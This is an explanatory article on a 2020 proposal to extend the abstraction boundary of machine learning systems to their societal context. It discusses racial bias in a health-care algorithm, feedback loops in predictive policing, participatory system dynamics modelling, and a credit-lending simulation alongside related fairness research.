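# Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary: a 2020 proposal by Donald Martin Jr., Andrew Smart and colleagues to model the society around a machine learning system

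## What is the abstraction boundary of a machine learning system, and why did the authors want to extend it?

A machine learning system learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its abstraction boundary is the line between what its designers represent and analyse as part of the system and what they leave out. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have mostly drawn this line around the model, the data that go into it and the predictions that come out. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) proposed extending it to cover the society around the system, including the people who pay for it, build it, use it and are affected by its decisions.

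### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

An algorithm widely used in American health care illustrates the kind of error they had in mind. Hospitals and insurers used it to pick patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. In October 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published a study of it, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using data that outside researchers seldom get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' medical records. Their main sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

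At the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

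The problem came from the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The programmes were for people with great medical need, which is hard to measure. Insurance claims record spending to the dollar, so the developers trained the model to predict the next year's spending instead. It did that about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues say the likely reasons include poverty, transport, low trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though the model did not use race as an input, and checking only the accuracy of its predictions for each group would not have revealed the problem.

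The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the researchers changed the label from future cost to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

In a shorter companion paper of May 2020, *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, the same five authors traced the algorithm to two beliefs about causes (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020). One was that special programmes for high-risk patients would bring down costs across the health system. The other was that sicker patients, whatever their background, would have spent more on care in the past, and that nothing else affected their spending. The second belief was false, and it entered the project before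 anyone trained a model, during problem formulation, the stage when data scientists turn a broad goal into something a model can predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues had already located the mistake at that stage. The companion paper adds the question of whose beliefs shape that stage. Martin and colleagues think African Americans with experience of the health system would probably have averted the outcome if they had taken part on equal terms. They may be right, but the hospital study did not test this, and it is much better evidence of where the mistake lay than of any particular way to prevent it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault using hospital records, and they note that scholars had known of the spending gap for at least two decades, so a developer who had read that literature could also have avoided the error.

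### Where to draw the line

In computer science, abstraction means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. This is useful because it allows the same classification algorithm to serve a bank, an employer and a court. The 2020 proposal takes its concern about what abstraction does to fairness directly from Selbst, boyd and colleagues' *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and they call it an "abstraction error" to treat fairness as a property of a technical tool inside such a system.

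They distinguish three frames, each of which puts the boundary in a different place. For example, a court might use a tool that estimates whether a defendant awaiting trial will fail to appear. In the algorithmic frame, the tool's designer asks only whether the model captures the relation between the data and the outcomes, and cannot even define fairness. In the data frame, the designer also examines the inputs and outputs, and can check, for example, whether error rates differ by race. Most fairness research uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds human decisions and institutions, above all the judge, who sees the score and then decides whether to release the defendant. The tool's maker might guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay under some limit if the court uses certain score thresholds. But a judge who follows the tool only some of the time in effect changes those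 thresholds, and the guarantee may no longer hold.

Selbst and colleagues also name five traps that await designers who leave the social setting out:

- The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold, as when a designer vouches for the scores and forgets the judge.
- Designers fall into the portability trap when they carry a tool from one setting to another, say from hiring to bail, where its assumptions no longer fit.
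- The formalism trap is to take a mathematical formula for the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and which people continue to dispute.
- The ripple effect trap catches those who overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it; a score for dangerousness may draw a court's attention away from rehabilitation.
- In the solutionism trap, nobody considers that the best answer may involve no technology, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default.

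They advise putting at least one social element inside the boundary along with the technical one. They do not recommend including the entire network of people and things, because that would lose the benefits of abstraction.

Martin and colleagues accept the diagnosis but object that the critics never defined the context they wanted included. Earlier papers used "sociotechnical puzzle", "complex social reality" and "the broader context" interchangeably, and Martin and colleagues think this vagueness is part of the reason designers keep leaving context out. So they offer a definition that treats society as a complex adaptive system, which has many interacting parts that adjust to one another. They also propose a process for comparing what different people believe causes a problem, and a modelling method called system dynamics, which represents problems through feedback loops, accumulations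 and delays.

Vagueness is probably only part of the explanation. Selbst and colleagues emphasize the culture of computer science, which prizes code that works anywhere, and a better definition would not change that. They also warn that some situations cannot be modelled well, either because people still contest what fairness means there or because an adequate model would need an impossible amount of information. An approximation may then do as much harm as good. This is a problem for Martin and colleagues, who propose to supply missing context largely by modelling it. They want the modelling to start before a team has settled on a product, when it can still decide not to use machine learning, which partly answers this objection.

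### Feedback loops

Much of their case for a wider boundary depends on feedback loops, which are chains of causes that return to their starting point. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change and a balancing loop counteracts it.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. This creates a reinforcing loop, because officers record crimes where the software sends them, and those records feed the next prediction. In a 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland, Kristian Lum and William Isaac, later one of the proposal's five authors, showed that the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) then used a simple mathematical model to prove why this happens.

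Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for neighbourhood A and one for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. With *a* balls for A and *b* for B in the urn, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

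11*b* / (10*a* + 11*b*).

When the urn is evenly split, B's expected share of new balls is 52.4%, which is also the share of patrols it should get if patrols are to match crime. But once B holds 60% of the balls, it can expect 62.3% of the new ones. Its expected share of new balls always exceeds its share of the existing balls, so its lead tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues show that, with probability 1, the model sends every patrol to B in the long run, however small the difference in crime rates. Even if the rates are exactly equal, the model does not settle on an even split. The long-run split is random, with probabilities that depend on the balls in the urn at the start.

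They also found a fix. If officers spend 90% of their days in one neighbourhood, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there, which cancels the effect of the extra visits. In simulations with the Oakland data, the urn then settled near the true ratio of crime rates. The fix changes only the software's inputs, but deriving it required a model that included the patrols. Ensign and colleagues also assumed that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and they concede that the fix might not work otherwise.

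### Why not causal graphs?

By 2020 some fairness researchers were already modelling causes explicitly. They usually used directed acyclic graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Structural causal models and causal Bayesian networks build on these diagrams. Researchers can use them to ask, for instance, how much of a difference between two groups in a dataset comes through an unfair causal path. Isaac had co-written a 2018 paper on fairness and causal Bayesian networks with Silvia Chiappa.

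Martin and colleagues object first to how people use these methods. Researchers mostly use them to measure unfairness in a dataset or to build a fair model from biased data, so they correct the inputs or outcomes of a system whose purpose somebody else has already fixed. In the health-care case, a team might use a graph of this kind to adjust its cost predictions without anyone asking whether cost was the right thing to predict. Martin and colleagues also object that the graphs can't contain cycles, so they can't represent the feedback loop in which police use predictions to direct patrols, patrols produce records, and those records are used to make new predictions. The companion paper adds the more practical objection that causal graphs are stand-alone tools, whereas system dynamics comes with established routines for building a model in a group.

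The point about cycles is weaker than it looks, because an acyclic graph can represent feedback if the modeller gives every variable a date. Monday's prediction affects Monday's patrols, which affect Tuesday's prediction, and the graph has no cycle. Such a graph soon becomes unwieldy over a long period, and it hides the loop that a system dynamics diagram shows. That is a fair reason to prefer the loop diagram when talking to people who are not specialists. Changing the method also does not resolve how to represent race and gender. Martin and colleagues cite critics who object to treating either as a single variable in a causal graph, but they leave the question open for their own models.

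### The authors and the paper

Donald Martin Jr., the first author, worked at Google. He signed *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (Martin, 2023), published in July 2023, as head of a team called Societal Context Understanding Tools and Solutions. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, also at Google, had earlier used language technology to study racial disparities in policing, according to his Tech Policy Press profile. Jill Kuhlberg, of System Stars, co-authored a 2019 study of Latino families in a public housing development, which the companion paper cites as an example of participatory modelling. Andrew Smart, the fourth author and also at Google, had studied anthropology, philosophy and cognitive science, and his MINT profile lists earlier work on aviation safety and medical devices. Isaac was at DeepMind, Google's sister company. The paper has no breakdown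 of who wrote which part, so its claims are attributed here to all five.

Smart and Inioluwa Deborah Raji contributed equally to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which sets out a five-stage internal audit for companies to use on their own systems before launch. Raji, Smart and colleagues quoted the passage on the abstraction error to warn against judging a system by its metrics alone.

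*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* appeared in June 2020 on arXiv, a public server for research papers. Google's publication page, which credits only Martin, Kuhlberg and Isaac (2020), lists no journal or conference for it. Martin and colleagues contributed the companion paper to Machine Learning in Real Life, a workshop at the 2020 ICLR conference.

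## What is societal context in this account, and how would a product team take it in?

Martin and colleagues use "societal context" to mean the social and cultural surroundings in which people conceive, build and use a technical system. They see these surroundings as a complex adaptive system, which means nobody can predict how the whole will behave from its parts alone.

### Society as a complex adaptive system

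City traffic is a good example. *Using community-based system dynamics modeling to understand the complex systems* (Langellier, Kuhlberg and colleagues, 2019) describes how a growing city's roads fill up and driving takes longer, so some drivers switch to trains or bicycles, which relieves the roads. This is a balancing feedback loop. The same city shows the other features that matter to the argument. Control is distributed, because each commuter reacts only to the roads and fares they meet. Effects are delayed, since a new rail line may take years to change where people live. They can also be non-linear, as when a few more cars turn a busy road into a standing queue. History matters, because a city that built motorways decades ago still has residents who depend on them. Traffic jams are emergent, meaning that they arise from thousands of separate decisions without anyone intending them.

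The American sociologist Walter Buckley applied the idea of a complex adaptive system to society in 1968. According to *An introduction to "Society as a complex adaptive system"*, written for a reprint of his paper, he was arguing against the view, which went back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, that a society returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. Buckley thought that societies build new structure as they adapt. If he was right, institutions may reorganise themselves around a bad machine learning product, whereas on Pareto's view its effects should fade.

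### Agents, precepts and artifacts

Martin and colleagues divide societal context into agents, precepts and artifacts. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an organisation or a machine. Precepts are the internal rules, beliefs, values and assumptions that drive and limit what an agent does, and they are mostly invisible and very hard to measure. Artifacts are whatever agents' behaviour produces, including laws, buildings and data. The three form a loop because the artifacts people encounter change their precepts.

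The types overlap. A criminal justice system is an artifact because people created it, and also an agent because it acts. A machine learning system is an artifact too, and once deployed, it is also an intervention in society, aimed at a problem that certain people perceive. Martin and colleagues note that it can count as an agent as well.

Since almost everything in society fits one of the three types, the model does not by itself tell a designer what to include. Martin and colleagues narrow it down by concentrating on four kinds of precept:

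- Perceived needs range from food and water to safety, fairness and justice.
- A perceived problem is the gap between a need and how well someone thinks it is being met.
- A causal theory is someone's belief about what causes a problem, and it is always incomplete.
- Goals and strategies are plans for meeting a need or solving a problem. They often rest on a causal theory: a job-seeker who blames the local economy may move to another city, while one who blames a lack of training may enrol in a college.

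### A pre-trial risk tool, worked through

Martin and colleagues return several times to the pre-trial risk tool but never apply every part of their model to it. A full application, with illustrative details, might go as follows.

| Precept | Court and developer | Defendant's family |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived need | Better decisions about whom to release | A household that stays together and keeps its income |
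| Perceived problem | Too many released defendants miss their hearings | Detention before trial costs people their jobs |
| Causal theory | Some defendants are unreliable, and their records show which | People miss hearings because they cannot leave work, find transport or keep track of dates |
| Goal and strategy | Score defendants and detain those at high risk | Send reminders and help with transport |

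The court pays for the tool, so the court's causal theory shapes it. The developer trains a model on past records to predict who will miss a hearing, and leaves out transport and working hours because the court's theory does not include them as causes. The family is a peripheral stakeholder, meaning someone a product affects who is neither its buyer nor its intended user. Nobody asks for the family's view.

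The loop begins once the court starts using the tool. Judges who see a score in every case may start to see release mainly as a question of risk, or they may learn to discount scores that seem too harsh. A detained defendant may lose their job, and that loss of stability may raise their next score. Other defendants may decide that the court is unfair and cooperate less. These defendants' later records are new artifacts, which the developer may use to train the next version.

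### The argument for involving more people

The case for changing product development runs in five steps:

1. No one can see the whole of societal context, so every causal theory is incomplete.
2. The people who fund and run a product still rely on their own causal theories, mostly unspoken, to decide which factors matter, whom the product is for and whether to use machine learning at all.
3. Those theories can leave out people whom the product affects, along with their view of the problem.
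4. Products built on such theories are more likely to have unfair results.
5. Adding the theories of users and affected people would give a more complete picture and lead to fairer products.

Martin and colleagues argue for the first step, which follows from distributed control, and cite earlier work on people's inability to track feedback and delay in their heads. For the claim about unspoken theories, they rely on other people's research, such as the work by psychologists, cited in the companion paper, which found that people infer causes from intuitive theories they already hold. Martin and colleagues did not study any product teams themselves. They support the link to unfair results mainly with cases such as the health-care algorithm that treated spending as a measure of need.

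The last step is largely an assumption, and the proposal depends on it. If every causal theory is incomplete, so are those of the people who join. They can share a blind spot, or their theories can contradict each other instead of filling each other's gaps. The assumption is reasonable where people see different parts of a system. For example, a family knows what happened to the household after an arrest, which a judge seldom finds out. The assumption is weaker for slow effects that nobody notices, which is one reason to build models as well as hold discussions.

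Martin and colleagues find four weaknesses in how companies develop products. Funding and product teams often lack diversity, which narrows the range of causal theories they produce. The process ignores that society is a complex adaptive system. Teams do not make their causal theories explicit, so nobody can test them, and they often base decisions on whatever data are available. Finally, companies often exclude peripheral stakeholders, including policymakers and the groups most vulnerable to unfair results, when deciding what to build.

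Martin and colleagues treat team diversity as beyond the scope of their paper. This is an awkward omission because the team still decides what to do with what outsiders tell it.

### From workshop to requirements document

To address the other three weaknesses, Martin and colleagues propose collaborative causal theory formation, which means drawing out, comparing and combining the causal theories of builders, users and affected people. They would do this through community based system dynamics, a form of system dynamics in which people living with a problem learn to build the models themselves.

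The 2020 paper leaves the practical details to the method's own literature. Ballard, Farrell and Long (2020), in *Community‐Based System Dynamics for Mobilizing Communities to Advance School Health*, describe three projects in St. Louis and Washington, DC. A core team of three to five people plans the work and decides how to recruit participants. Its members bring knowledge of the community, modelling, group facilitation and the organisation concerned. In scripted exercises, participants then list their hopes and fears, sketch graphs of how things have changed over time and work in small groups to draw maps of causes. The core team merges the maps and brings the result to a later session, where participants criticise it, revise it and suggest what to do about the problem.

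The commuting example comes from a project of this kind on food, transport and health in Latin American cities. Kuhlberg, one of the 2020 paper's five authors, co-wrote a paper on the project. Its core teams had about two months to prepare each workshop. The workshops lasted a day or a day and a half, with an hour for the first diagrams. In three workshops, 62 participants from ten countries identified 98 variables and 52 possible policy measures.

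Martin and colleagues want product managers, user researchers and fairness researchers to add such sessions to the short "sprints" in which companies develop product ideas. Each session would produce diagrams of a shared causal theory and show who else should join the next round. The theory would then go into the product requirements document, from which engineers design the machine learning system, and would guide their choice of data and model. In the pre-trial example, the team might ask for data on transport and working hours, or might decide that the court needs a reminder service and no risk score. Martin and colleagues warn product teams to expect a "painstaking journey".

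A recent project in Los Angeles County came close to this part of the procedure, although it used a survey and an online town hall instead of system dynamics. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) consulted 30 residents about a proposed phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk, partly from photographs. They did this before anyone had trained a model, and turned the answers into provisional design requirements, each traceable to what residents had said. This kind of record is therefore feasible, but the app hasn't been built, so nobody knows whether the record leads to a better one. The team had also chosen the product before consulting residents, who commented on sketches of an app. 65.5% named cost as a barrier to acting on the app's advice, and a risk score would not lower that cost.

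### Who takes part?

The research team chose the participants for the Latin American workshops, mostly policymakers, academics and people from non-profit organisations. It chose them for their expertise in food or transport, not because they had trouble getting to work or affording good food. Organisers usually make this choice. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and project leads had selected the participants in 74 of them.

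Isaac and Prabhakaran, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later helped write *Power to the People?* (2022), a critique of participatory AI. In it, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues point out that invitations typically miss the worst-off, people with low literacy, people without spare time and people outside the right networks. Martin and colleagues do not say who should choose the participants. They expect each round to reveal more groups to invite, which helps a little but relies on the people already taking part to notice who is missing.

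In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use the appearance of participation to make their plans look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation, which is short-term, and participation as justice, which requires a long partnership. They cite the companion paper in their discussion of consultation.

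That is only partly fair. Martin and colleagues want community members to be partners, not "mere informants", and to learn modelling themselves. But a few sessions added to a product sprint do look like consultation, and the 2020 paper sets no terms for a longer partnership, such as who pays for it or who owns the models. Ownership matters because, as Martin and colleagues warn, a precise model of a marginalised group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit that group. Their answer is again to work with the group as partners, which is well meant but offers little protection.

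Cost is another obstacle. Sloane and colleagues note that companies expect to take a product to new places at little extra expense, but consultation has to suit each place. Martin and colleagues concede that they don't yet have a method for companies with customers all over the world.

### What if causal theories conflict?

Martin and colleagues expect participants to combine their theories and negotiate what fairness means, but they give no rule for cases where people cannot agree. The diagram does give participants something definite to argue about, which the school projects show is a strength of the method. Ballard and colleagues report that participants in Washington had a long debate about the role of discipline in their diagram and eventually agreed on what "exclusionary discipline" meant and how it damaged students' behavioural health.

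However, those participants all wanted healthier students. A court that wants fewer missed hearings and a family that wants someone home may still disagree even if they understand each other perfectly. A diagram can include both of their theories, but the developer has to choose what the model will predict. It also matters a lot who merges the diagrams. Langellier and colleagues report that the facilitators of the Lima workshop drafted a merged diagram over lunch and then presented it to the group for criticism.

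How to represent race and gender is an open question that people will probably dispute. Martin and colleagues hope communities will help answer it as they describe the causes of their own problems.

### Can participants stop a product?

The 2020 proposal lets a team conclude that machine learning is the wrong tool, but it gives participants no veto. One question Birhane and colleagues pose to organisers is how participants can challenge a product's existence. They say participants usually cannot do so when a company uses participation to improve its design process, but can when a community sets the agenda itself, which is rare in AI. They also argue that meetings convened by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the law involves force. On that view, even an excellent workshop would not entitle a vendor to settle how courts decide whom to detain.

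In Delgado and colleagues' review, 8 of the 80 projects involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. The sample partly explains why there were none, since a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably not have led to a paper about designing an AI system.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. Of those surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. None of the interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with users or other affected people, and nearly all said that management or a client had set them. Most of the survey participants came from a paid research platform, so the percentages are rough, but the results still support Martin and colleagues' complaint about who is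 missing when companies decide what to build. They also suggest a reason for this absence that the 2020 paper hardly discusses. Eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell it, and a better way of drawing out causal theories would not remove those conflicts.

Early participation does happen in other settings. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, with an emphasis on public, civic and humanitarian work. People took part in problem formulation in 85 of them, in model training in 16 and in model development in 9. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions and warns against reading the catalogue as a census, so these counts don't show how common early participation is.

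*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests a stricter standard, under which participation means documented influence that someone can link to a change in an AI system or its governance. By that standard, a causal diagram in a requirements document would count only if it changed what the company built or how it governed the product.

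## What does the paper's lending simulation show?

Martin and colleagues illustrate the modelling they want product teams to do by simulating a lender that uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan. Two changes to the lender's policy produced almost the same profit but had different effects on the credit scores of two groups of borrowers. A lender that looked only at profit would have missed this difference. The simulation is a good demonstration of the method but weak evidence about lending.

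### System dynamics and its diagrams

System dynamics dates from the 1950s, when Jay Forrester of MIT applied his knowledge of control systems and early aircraft simulators to supply chains. Managers could not work out why their inventories and orders kept swinging. Forrester's computer model, which he described in *Industrial Dynamics*, showed that they were causing the swings by ignoring the feedback from their own decisions. For instance, a manager who is short of stock may order more, see no improvement and order again before the first delivery arrives. Researchers have since used system dynamics in epidemiology, education and public policy.

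Modellers usually begin with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. The lending diagram has two loops:

- In the reinforcing loop, payments raise a group's average credit score, so its members receive more loans, there are more borrowers, and they make more payments.
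- In the balancing loop, defaults lower the average score, so fewer members qualify for loans and fewer are in a position to default again.

Two short lines across an arrow mark a delay, such as the time repayments take to improve a score. If a group has many defaults, the reinforcing loop can become a vicious circle, because people who are refused loans lose the chance to rebuild their scores.

Modellers include any factor they think matters, even if nobody has measured it. Leaving one out for lack of data amounts to assuming it has no effect, which Martin and colleagues call "probably the wrongest assumption of them all".

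A stock and flow diagram adds the detail a computer needs to run the simulation. Stocks are quantities that build up or run down, and flows are the rates at which they do so. The stocks in this model are the number of borrowers and the average credit score. New loans add borrowers, while full repayment and default remove them. Clouds at the ends of the flows mark the edge of the model, where borrowers enter and leave.

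The number of borrowers at time *t* is

*O*(*t*) = *O*₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (*r* − *p* − *f*) d*t*

where *O*₀ is the number at the start, *r* is the number of people who receive loans each year, *p* is the number who finish repaying and *f* is the number who default. The repayment flow is

*p* = *O* · *x* / *y*

where *x* is the probability that a borrower repays and *y* is the average length of a loan in years.

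### The experiment

The imaginary lender wants to earn more and lend to more people. One policy it considers is lowering the credit score needed for a loan by 50%, and the other is giving borrowers with lower scores more time to repay. The first policy only changes a number in the model, but the second adds a new balancing loop because it ties the length of a loan to the borrower's score.

Martin and colleagues ran the model for 20 simulated years and introduced the change at year 10. Both policies raised the lender's cumulative profit by nearly the same amount. The researchers then ran the model for two groups that started with the same average score, 550, and differed only in their probability of repaying, which was 0.8 for Group A and 0.6 for Group B.

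With the lower threshold, Group A's score rose and the gap between the groups widened. With longer loans, both groups' scores rose, especially Group B's, and the remaining gap was smaller than under the lower threshold. Martin and colleagues explain that a lower threshold brings in more borrowers and therefore more defaults, which each carry a large penalty, and that Group B has more of these defaults. Longer loans slow the rate of default and give people more time to build their scores through monthly payments.

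### Why longer loans look better

Some illustrative numbers, not taken from the paper, help show what longer loans do in a model like this. Suppose each group has 1,000 borrowers with five-year loans. By the repayment formula, 160 people a year finish repaying in Group A and 120 in Group B. The paper gives no formula for defaults, but if they follow the same pattern, *f* = *O*(1 − *x*)/*y*, 40 people a year default in Group A and 80 in Group B. Each group then loses 200 borrowers a year, so 200 new loans a year keep its size steady.

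Now suppose the lender switches everyone to ten-year loans and goes on making 200 new loans a year to each group.

| | Borrowers in each group | Group A: repay / default per year | Group B: repay / default per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year loans | 1,000 | 160 / 40 | 120 / 80 |
| Just after the switch | 1,000 | 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 |
| Ten years after the switch | 1,632 | 131 / 33 | 98 / 65 |
| In the long run | 2,000 | 160 / 40 | 120 / 80 |

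Yearly defaults halve at first, then climb back to their old level as the number of borrowers doubles. In any one year a borrower in Group B is half as likely to default as before, which helps the group's average score, but 40% of the group's loans still end in default. Defaults are still well below their long-run level ten years after the switch, when the paper's simulation ends. The paper's model is more complicated because scores also affect lending, but some of the benefit it shows from longer loans may also come from spreading the same defaults over more years.

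### How much does the simulation prove?

The result for the lower threshold has a more serious problem. Martin and colleagues write that this policy "appears to disadvantage" Group B, but they also report that the curves without any policy change follow the lower-threshold curves so closely that they are barely visible. If so, most of the widening in the gap happens without the policy, and the lower threshold barely changes either group's scores. This would make sense if the average score depends on the share of borrowers who default, because a lower threshold adds borrowers without changing that share. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the lower threshold fails to help Group B than that it harms the group.

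The repayment probabilities are fixed throughout the simulation. In reality, a borrower with a longer loan might default less because the monthly payments are smaller, or more because there are more years in which to lose a job. Martin and colleagues say the probability stands for everything unobserved that affects repayment, such as income and education. The model therefore omits the reasons Group B repays less often, although the paper wants designers to include this kind of societal context.

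The profit figures also depend on an assumed average payment of $1,000 a month per borrower. If that payment stays the same when a loan goes from five years to ten, the borrower pays $120,000 instead of $60,000. The paper doesn't specify whether payments fall when loans get longer. If they don't, a policy that raises credit scores could still leave borrowers poorer.

Martin and colleagues give few other values, so their results are hard to check. For example, they omit the original credit score threshold. If it were 600 on the usual American scale of 300 to 850, halving it would let everyone qualify, a drastic policy to compare with longer loans. They recommend sensitivity analysis, in which modellers vary uncertain values to see whether the results hold, but report none for this model. They also built the model without involving borrowers, against their own advice.

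Martin, Smart and colleagues describe the model as a deliberate simplification but say that its lessons about taking a holistic view "hold in general". One lesson is that two policies can earn the same profit but treat borrowers differently, and a single example is enough to show this. The simulation can't settle whether longer loans are better than a lower threshold for real borrowers, which is an empirical question.

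### Other models of lending over time

Two years earlier, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, had studied a similar problem with a simpler model and better data. They followed a single round of lending, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 together with repayment rates for Black and White borrowers. They assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes off 150. If the probability of repayment is ρ, the expected change is

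75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive only if ρ is more than two-thirds. Applied to the 2020 paper's groups, these figures give an average gain of 30 points per loan for Group A and a loss of 15 for Group B. Lending more to Group B would then lower its average score, however good the lender's intentions.

Liu and colleagues compared a bank that only maximised profit with banks that also had to meet a fairness rule. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, it could profit only from borrowers with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so it didn't lend to people whom a loan would probably hurt. A rule that it lend to the same share of each group made it lend to some of those people, and the average credit score of Black borrowers fell. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank was so cautious that the same rule caused no such fall. Another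 rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group. It did not lower the average score in either case, although Liu and colleagues showed mathematically that it can in others.

These results also assume, among other things, that being refused a loan has no effect on a person's score, but the assumptions are clear enough for others to change. The 2020 simulation adds a longer period, explicit feedback loops and a policy that changes the terms of a loan, not just who gets one. Delayed effects can also be studied without system dynamics. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) had already rewritten the model by Liu and colleagues as a structural causal model, a kind of tool that Martin and colleagues distinguish from their own.

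More recent work has reached different conclusions by changing what happens after a loan decision. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) let the same people apply again with their new scores. They found conditions under which giving more weight to fairness eventually leaves both the lender and the disadvantaged group at least as well off, and one of them better off. If someone the lender would narrowly have rejected gets a loan and repays it, lending to them again is less risky. If they default, the lender can avoid further losses by turning them down next time. Tests on credit score data showed the same pattern. But Valdrighi and colleagues also found that judging a lender by the accuracy of its decisions can be misleading. Defaults lower people's scores and make it easier to predict that they will not repay, so the lender's accuracy can improve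 because its borrowers are worse off.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) added the effect of lending on who applies. Its simulation had 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men were wealthier at the start. Approvals and greater wealth both encouraged a group to apply again. A lender trained to follow equal opportunity soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates, but men applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The final wealth gap was 1,087 in the simulation's units, not much below the 1,181 produced by a lender optimised only for profit. Penalising the lender for the wealth gap instead reduced the gap to about 47, and the lender kept roughly two-thirds of the maximum profit.

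This result also depends on what the modellers left out. Borrowers in the simulation lose nothing when they default, so the harm that Liu and colleagues worried about cannot occur. Palit and colleagues also note that equal opportunity and pure profit-seeking both did long-term harm in their simulation, whereas only equal opportunity did in an earlier one by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues.

Real lending data is also incomplete, because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a learning method that accounts for the missing outcomes. In a simulated lending market, it was as fair as a method that had been given those outcomes, and it earned the lender more. These simulations do not replace a test on real borrowers. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates long-term fairness in lending and other areas, takes its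 assumptions from earlier studies. Its developers call it a form of "what-if" analysis that they have not validated against the real world.

These models support the general case for a wider boundary, because adding repeat applications or discouraged applicants can change which policy looks best. For the same reason, one simulation is not enough to justify choosing a lending policy.

### Where should the boundary stop?

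If every added factor might change the answer, designers need a way to decide when to stop. The rule in system dynamics is to model a problem rather than the whole system. Modellers define the problem with a reference mode, a graph over time that shows the present trend, the desired trend and the gap between them.

The choice of graph matters because it sets the problem, which determines most of what the model can reveal. A lender worried about falling profits may have no reason to follow people after they default, but those people are central to the problem of household debt. Martin and colleagues question their own example, asking whether every credit score ought to rise, whether rising scores are good if fewer people can borrow, and whether financial well-being would be a better thing to measure. Because the answers shape the model, they want affected people to help answer such questions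 through community based system dynamics.

Modellers can then "challenge the clouds" by asking whether the people and things outside the diagram affect what is inside it. In the lending model, one cloud supplies an endless stream of applicants. The simulation by Palit and colleagues suggests that this is a bad assumption if rejected groups stop applying. People who default disappear into another cloud, though in reality they may apply again or turn to a more expensive lender. If somebody has thought of a missing factor, modellers can add it to the simulation and see whether the preferred policy changes. If it doesn't under any plausible values, the factor can probably stay out.

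Forrester's own *Urban Dynamics*, which applied his method to the growth and decline of cities, shows how badly the choice of boundary can go wrong. According to *A Systemic Shift*, a history of his work, systems theory assumes that complex systems have similar organising principles even when their purposes differ, which helps to explain how a professor of management came to model cities. Kevin Baker later criticised the book in the essay *Model Metropolis*. A summary on the software company Glitch's blog says that Forrester built in negative assumptions about low-income residents, and that his predictions influenced the Nixon administration's cuts to social services for the urban poor. His simulated city had "no neighborhoods, no parks, no roads, no suburbs" and no racial conflict.

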